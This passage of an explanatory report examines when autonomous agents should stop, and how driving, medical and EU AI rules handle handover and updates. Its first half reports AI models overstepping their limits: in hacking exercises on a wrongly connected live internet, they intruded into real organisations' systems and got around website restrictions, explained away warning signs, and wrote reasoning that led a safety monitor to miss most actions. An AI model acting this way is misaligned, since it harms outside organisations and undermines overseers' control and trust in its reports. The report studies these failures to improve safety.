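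None of these figures measures how often an agent carried on when it should have asked. Estimating that would require reviewing a random sample of the actions agents took without asking. Most such actions are probably harmless. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000.

### Agents that carried on

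In four incidents that Anthropic analysed in September 2026, agents had good reason to stop and usually didn't. Anthropic had been testing Claude models on hacking exercises built by an outside partner. It told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. The models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

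This distribution shift was unusual because it changed whether the consequences were real. Many of Anthropic's training tasks are simulated, and the company thinks its models may tend to assume they are in a simulation when they are uncertain. There were many signs that the environment was real, and the models responded to them differently.

- **Claude Mythos 5** repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the environment was simulated. Anthropic reran parts of the episode with stronger evidence to the contrary, and the model mentioned possible harm more often but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
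- **An internal research model** tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a copy. When it later recognised its mistake, it stopped at once. In most reruns, however, it continued.
- **Claude Opus 4.7** recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.
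- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** attacked outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task. Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth, but it is a reminder that an agent needs a working way to quit.

Mythos 5 had enough information to recognise that the system was real. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same evidence piece by piece, without the history of the task, they were much more likely to recognise that it was. The copy working on the task interpreted the evidence in a way that let it continue, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning. A second opinion from a copy that was not working on the task might have helped more than a detector of unfamiliar inputs, since the model had already seen the warning signs and explained them away.

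Anthropic had made a similar mistake about its own models. In July 2026, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had said they were in a simulation. By September, Anthropic considered that description too generous and wrote that it should not have inferred what Claude believed from what Claude said.

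The incidents were rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and found no other incidents as serious. But few of those runs can have combined a hacking task, a false assurance and an open connection, so the low count is weak evidence of how the models would behave under those conditions. Anthropic therefore built simulated tests in which the task had no permitted solution and the right response was to give up.

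| Model | Took a severely harmful action in a hacking exercise | Tried to get around its restrictions in ordinary computing tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% of runs | 48% of runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The two newest models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did much better than Mythos 5, but they still took harmful actions in nearly a third of the hacking runs. The rates in ordinary use are probably lower, because the program running the test tried to provoke bad behaviour. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was fake.

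In October, Anthropic reported that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around restrictions on websites, both in tests and in the company's own internal use, according to Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Moon (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, writes that government websites were among them. Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Like California's order to keep Waymo off freeways, this restriction doesn't depend on the machine recognising that it should stop.

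### Training a model to stop

Anthropic's training partly explains Mythos 5's behaviour. The company prepared some training tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and rewarded the model only if it accepted failure and left the obstacle alone. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without. The version without them also lost points for asking unnecessary questions.

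Employees found the version without the tasks much more usable. Its safety test results were slightly worse, but within the normal variation between training runs. There was also weak evidence that the extra tasks made a model lazy. Anthropic released the version without them, but now calls leaving them out a mistake. It no longer believes the tasks had much to do with laziness, and thinks their absence probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusually bad behavior.

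A follow-up experiment supports this. Anthropic took a copy of the model from midway through training and continued training it on a wider range of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst, its median score for biased reasoning fell from 6 to 2. The released Mythos 5, which had started from the same copy, scored 4. The experiment measured how the model reasoned in a dozen simulated scenarios, so it is only indirect evidence about stopping in real ones. It also does not show how much harm the penalty for questions did.

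The penalty counts against asking when the agent applies the earlier rule, so the agent has to be more doubtful before it asks. Developers have an understandable reason to add it, since users notice needless questions but rarely notice when a question prevented a mistake.

### Would an uncooperative agent ask?

The discussion so far assumes that an agent will ask if it recognises the need. A misaligned agent, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, might hide its doubts to avoid being stopped. To address this, Plaut proposes training agents to be unsure what people want from them, so that they have a reason to ask.

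Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a folder, and the agent estimates a 60% chance that this includes deleting old drafts. Deleting them gains 10 points if the user wants it and loses 100 if not. Asking the user first loses 1 point.

$$\text{delete: } 0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 100 = -34 \qquad \text{ask: } 0.6 \times 10 - 1 = 5$$

Leaving the drafts alone is worth 0, so the agent asks. If it were certain that the user wanted the drafts gone, deleting would be worth 10 and asking only 9, so it would delete them without asking. An agent that earns 10 points for an empty folder, whatever the user wants, would also delete them without asking, because asking is worth only 5 when the user might say no. An agent has a reason to ask only if its objective depends on the person's wishes and it is also unsure what they are.

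Plaut's reply therefore answers the objection only if the training works, and developers need a way to check whether it has. An agent could learn to ask only during tests. Mythos 5 gives some reason for concern because it admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

The 2026 incidents fit neither a cooperative agent nor a scheming one very well. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no goals beyond the assigned task. In an earlier risk update, in April, it had similarly described Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5, as having no dangerous goals of its own but some willingness to misbehave to finish a task. Anthropic has also published case studies of models that pursued their own motives against a user's instructions, for example to protect another model, so the objection is more than hypothetical. But the failures in the September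 incidents came from agents that were too intent on their assigned task, and training them to give up is a plausible remedy.

Training is not enough by itself, because developers will not know in advance where it has failed. A separate monitor can catch some of the cases where an agent should have asked, if it doesn't rely on the agent's own account of what is happening. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the same monitor flagged about 50%.

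## What do safety rules require of adaptation and handover?

Developers decide how a system adapts and when it requests help, but in driving and medicine the law limits their choices. The main rules cover the conditions a system may operate in, how its maker may change it after approval, and how it hands over to people. The rules are much more precise about whether a person is available than about whether the system detects that it needs one.

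| Rule | What it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | Cars that drive themselves on motorways with a driver on standby | In force since January 2021 |
| UN Regulation 185 | Automated driving in general, with or without a driver on standby | Not yet in force, expected at the end of January 2027 |
| Texas licensing rules | Commercial driverless vehicles | In force since 28 May 2026 |
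| California emergency rules | Driverless cars | In force since 1 July 2026 |
| US change control plans | Medical devices, including those that use AI | In law since December 2022 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | "High-risk" AI systems | Apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

The UN's vehicle forum voted for Regulation 185 in June 2026, and UN News (2026) expected it to take effect about a month later. But in the official notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. The United States belongs to a parallel agreement with matching rules. Each country in that agreement decides whether to write the rules into its own law, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

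The EU has also delayed Articles 14 and 15 through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. They were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in certain products. They now apply from December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

### Declaring the conditions

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) limits where a car may drive itself. The road must be closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The top speed is 130 km/h, or 60 km/h if the car cannot change lanes by itself to reach a safe place to stop. These limits prevent much distribution shift without any detector. For example, a car on such a road is unlikely to meet someone pushing a bicycle across it, as the Uber car did in Tempe.

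The car must also "recognise all situations" in which it has to return control to the driver. No manufacturer could promise this in the literal sense, given the limits on detection that Fang and colleagues proved. In practice, the manufacturer declares which types of situation will trigger a request to take over, and the approval authority assesses the system against its documents and a set of tests.

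The regulation covers "unplanned events", but it defines them as events that are unknown in advance and yet very likely to happen, such as roadworks, bad weather or a load falling from a truck. These are foreseeable kinds of event that happen at unpredictable times. For situations without a specific test, the manufacturer must show that the car would do at least as well as a competent and careful human driver.

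Regulation 185 replaces the fixed list of roads with conditions that the manufacturer declares. According to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), from GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, the regulation relies less on pass-or-fail tests than on an audit of how the company manages safety, a "safety case" (a structured argument that the vehicle is safe) and monitoring on the road. This suits automated vehicles, which can meet far more situations than any test track can reproduce. But a safety case covers only the dangers somebody thought of, so the authority has to be good at finding dangers the company overlooked.

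In an October 2026 paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the British government lists requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching provision for assessing them.

Medical rules rely on a device's declared purpose. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises a device for a stated use, such as reading mammograms, and the EU AI Act requires instructions that describe foreseeable circumstances in which a system may become less accurate. A hospital can use this information to avoid unsuitable cases, but the information does not make the program itself reject a scan from an unfamiliar machine.

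### Ten seconds to take over

Regulation 157 sets out the handover almost second by second:

1. The car shows a visual request and adds a sound or a vibration. Any film on its built-in screen stops.
2. The car keeps driving. After four seconds at the latest, it steps up the warning.
3. If the driver has not taken over, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", but no sooner than ten seconds after the request. It may start earlier only after a severe failure.
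4. It turns on its hazard lights, brakes at no more than about 4 m/s² and stops in the safest place it can reach. It does not move again without input from a person.

At 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres per second, a car that kept its speed for the full ten seconds would need

$$36.1 \times 10 + \frac{36.1^2}{2 \times 4} \approx 524 \text{ metres}$$

to come to a stop. For an event known in advance, such as the end of the permitted road, the car must make its request early enough to stop before it gets there. For an unplanned event, it must make the request as soon as it detects the problem, which may leave much less than ten seconds.

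The regulation therefore does not rely on the driver in an emergency. The car must keep driving during the request, and if a collision is imminent it must brake as hard as necessary or swerve. Uber's test car instead suppressed its own braking for a second to give the operator time to act. Ten seconds looks reasonable for an ordinary handover. By the earlier estimate, about one in 80 older drivers who had been reading would need longer, in which case the car stops.

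The car must monitor whether the driver is available, using at least two signs such as blinking and deliberate head movements. Each sign may be up to 30 seconds old. If the signs are missing, the car can warn the driver for up to 15 seconds before it formally asks the driver to take over, and at least ten more seconds pass before it begins to stop. A driver who fell asleep could travel for 55 seconds, or about two kilometres at top speed, before the car began to stop, which is acceptable only if the car can handle everything it meets on the way.

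When the driver takes the wheel when asked, the car checks that the driver is attentive, for example that they are looking at the road or the mirrors. The check does not test whether the driver understands what is wrong. The co-pilots of Air France 447 were awake and at the controls, and would probably have passed a similar check.

Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council have proposed stricter handover rules for Regulation 185. Their October 2026 proposals would require the driver to respond appropriately before the handover counted as complete. The car would give up control gradually and could take it back if the driver was not controlling it safely. If there was too little time for a handover, the car would stop instead. These changes would begin to test how well people take over as well as how fast, but they may be years away, since GlobalAutoRegs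 gives January 2029 as the deadline for final drafts of the next amendments.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies a broader version of the same idea to high-risk systems. Makers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, spot anomalies, override their outputs and stop them safely. People must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. The article thus relies on people to notice many of the problems. Bainbridge's 1983 objection still applies, since people are bad at watching for rare faults in a machine that usually works.

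Articles 14 and 15 do not apply directly to cars, which the EU regulates under its vehicle-approval law. Under that law, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets separate rules for fully automated vehicles.

### Remote staff and emergencies

A robotaxi has no driver to monitor, so attention has turned to the people who advise it from elsewhere. In February 2026, Senator Markey sent 14 questions to seven companies. Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) presents the answers, including these figures for one-way message delay:

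| Company | Typical delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, agents in the US | 150 ms | Not listed |
| Waymo, agents abroad | 250 ms | Not listed |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not listed |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back | Not listed |
| Zoox | Not listed | 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | Not provided | Not provided |

Markey's report cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but says nobody has established a limit on delay for remote assistance. Such a limit would probably matter less than the report implies, because it would not have shortened the queue of requests during the San Francisco blackout.

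The report also criticises Waymo for using agents without US driving licences. About half of its agents work in the Philippines, where they need only a local licence, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. Knowledge of American road rules is clearly relevant to a question about a school bus, but the agent who gave the wrong answer in the Austin case was in Michigan, so a ban on overseas staff would not have prevented that mistake.

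All seven companies said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox, for instance, wrote that its robotaxi "would not act upon any resulting guidance that conflicts with reality". Markey's report cites the Austin case as a reason to doubt this.

The most important gap is that every company refused to disclose how often its staff intervene. Even if disclosed, that number would be hard to interpret alone. If one company's cars request help every 100 miles and another's every 1,000, the second company's cars might be more capable or might be worse at detecting problems. To tell which, a regulator would also need to know how often the cars failed to request help when they should have, how long they waited for a reply, and how many replies were wrong.

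On 31 March 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced a forthcoming bill that would set standards for staff location and qualifications, network delay, and reporting. Markey also asked NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, to investigate. NHTSA has since begun to update its guidance on automated driving, and the update may cover remote assistance, but the guidance is voluntary and the comment period runs until July 2027.

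Cities and states have focused on emergencies. After robotaxis blocked emergency crews, Texas began requiring licences and emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). A company must also declare that its vehicles can reach a minimal risk condition if their driving system fails, and the state can suspend the company's licence if the vehicles endanger the public.

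Under California's law, police can issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. Companies must keep a telephone line open for emergency services. Officials can also tell a company to keep its cars out of an area, and the company must pass the order to its fleet within two minutes. This last rule works even if no car recognises a fire or flood ahead, but it requires an official who knows about the danger and a working connection to the cars.

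Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a bill in Congress in July 2026 that would set standard procedures for when driverless vehicles meet emergency crews (Maxwell, 2026, *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies*). A proposal in Washington, DC, would let the city limit remote operators' hours, require them to hold a driving licence and set a ratio of operators to vehicles (Rogers, 2026, *DC Bill Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*).

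A fixed ratio would help on ordinary days but could still fail in a blackout. Two papers in the UN talks address that problem more directly. The European Commission suggests requiring an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, and Britain raises the possibility of rules for what a vehicle does when expected remote support does not arrive.

### Changing a system after approval

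An approved system may become outdated as conditions change, but updating it can introduce new faults. Normally, the maker of a medical device in the United States needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve certain changes in advance. In guidance that it finalised in December 2024, the FDA recommends that a plan for an AI device have three parts:

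1. **Description of modifications.** The maker lists each planned change in enough detail for someone to test it.
2. **Modification protocol.** This sets out the data for retraining, the tests, the pass marks, and how the maker will release and monitor the update.
3. **Impact assessment.** The maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

In the earlier example, a hospital's new scanner makes tumours look fainter. A plan could allow the program's maker to retrain it on images from new scanners. The maker could then release the update without another review if it found at least as many cancers as the previous version in a separate set of test images and raised no more false alarms. The maker could not use the same plan to make the program detect a different disease, because that would change the device's intended use.

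Open-ended learning does not fit this system because the FDA has to judge in advance whether the tests would catch a bad update, and it cannot do so for a change nobody has described. The plan may allow software to install updates automatically, but each update must stay within the approved limits and pass the approved tests.

Frequent updates would also make testing less effective. Suppose that a test wrongly passes 5% of harmful updates. If a system produced one harmful update a year, one would pass about every 20 years. If it produced one every day, about 18 would pass each year. The right answers needed to test an update may also arrive too late, since it can take years to establish who had cancer.

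The FDA's approach makes adaptation safer but slower. If the plan did not cover a shift, the maker may need a new review before it can respond, and patients get the outdated version in the meantime. The plan controls the response to a change after somebody has noticed it, but does not require the device to recognise an unfamiliar scan.

The EU AI Act similarly requires a new assessment when a high-risk system changes substantially. Changes that the provider specified at the first assessment do not count as substantial, even if the system continues to learn. Article 15 also requires high-risk systems that continue to learn to limit feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become part of the data it learns from.

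Driving rules are less settled. US carmakers certify their own vehicles, so Waymo needed no federal approval for its unsuccessful freeway update in November 2026. Under Regulation 157, software that matters to a car's approval has an identification number, so authorities can check whether the car still runs an approved version. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the Netherlands has proposed auditing how a company manages its AI models, including how it controls changes, which would avoid a new approval for each model update. Such audits would be faster than the FDA's method, but a well-run company can still release a bad update.

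### Testing whether a system notices

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, including those caused by their surroundings. It mentions backup systems and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. Neither Article 15 nor the driving and medical rules above set a minimum rate for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

Monitoring during use can partly make up for this. The European Commission has presented research on warning signs of risky driving before a crash. In data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, the distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 88%. But this measure would probably miss a car that drives smoothly into an empty closed lane.

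A regulator could also test directly whether a system notices unfamiliar situations, using scenes kept secret from the manufacturer. If the system has probability $p$ of responding safely to each scene, and the scenes are independent, it has probability $p^n$ of responding safely to all $n$. To show with 95% confidence that $p$ is above 90%, the system would have to pass 29 scenes out of 29, because $0.9^{29}$ is just under 5%. To show that $p$ is above 99%, it would have to pass 299 out of 299.

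The result would hold only for scenes like those the regulator had thought of. The regulator would also need new scenes after each test, since manufacturers would train on the old ones. The test should include ordinary scenes too, because otherwise a car that stopped for everything would pass.
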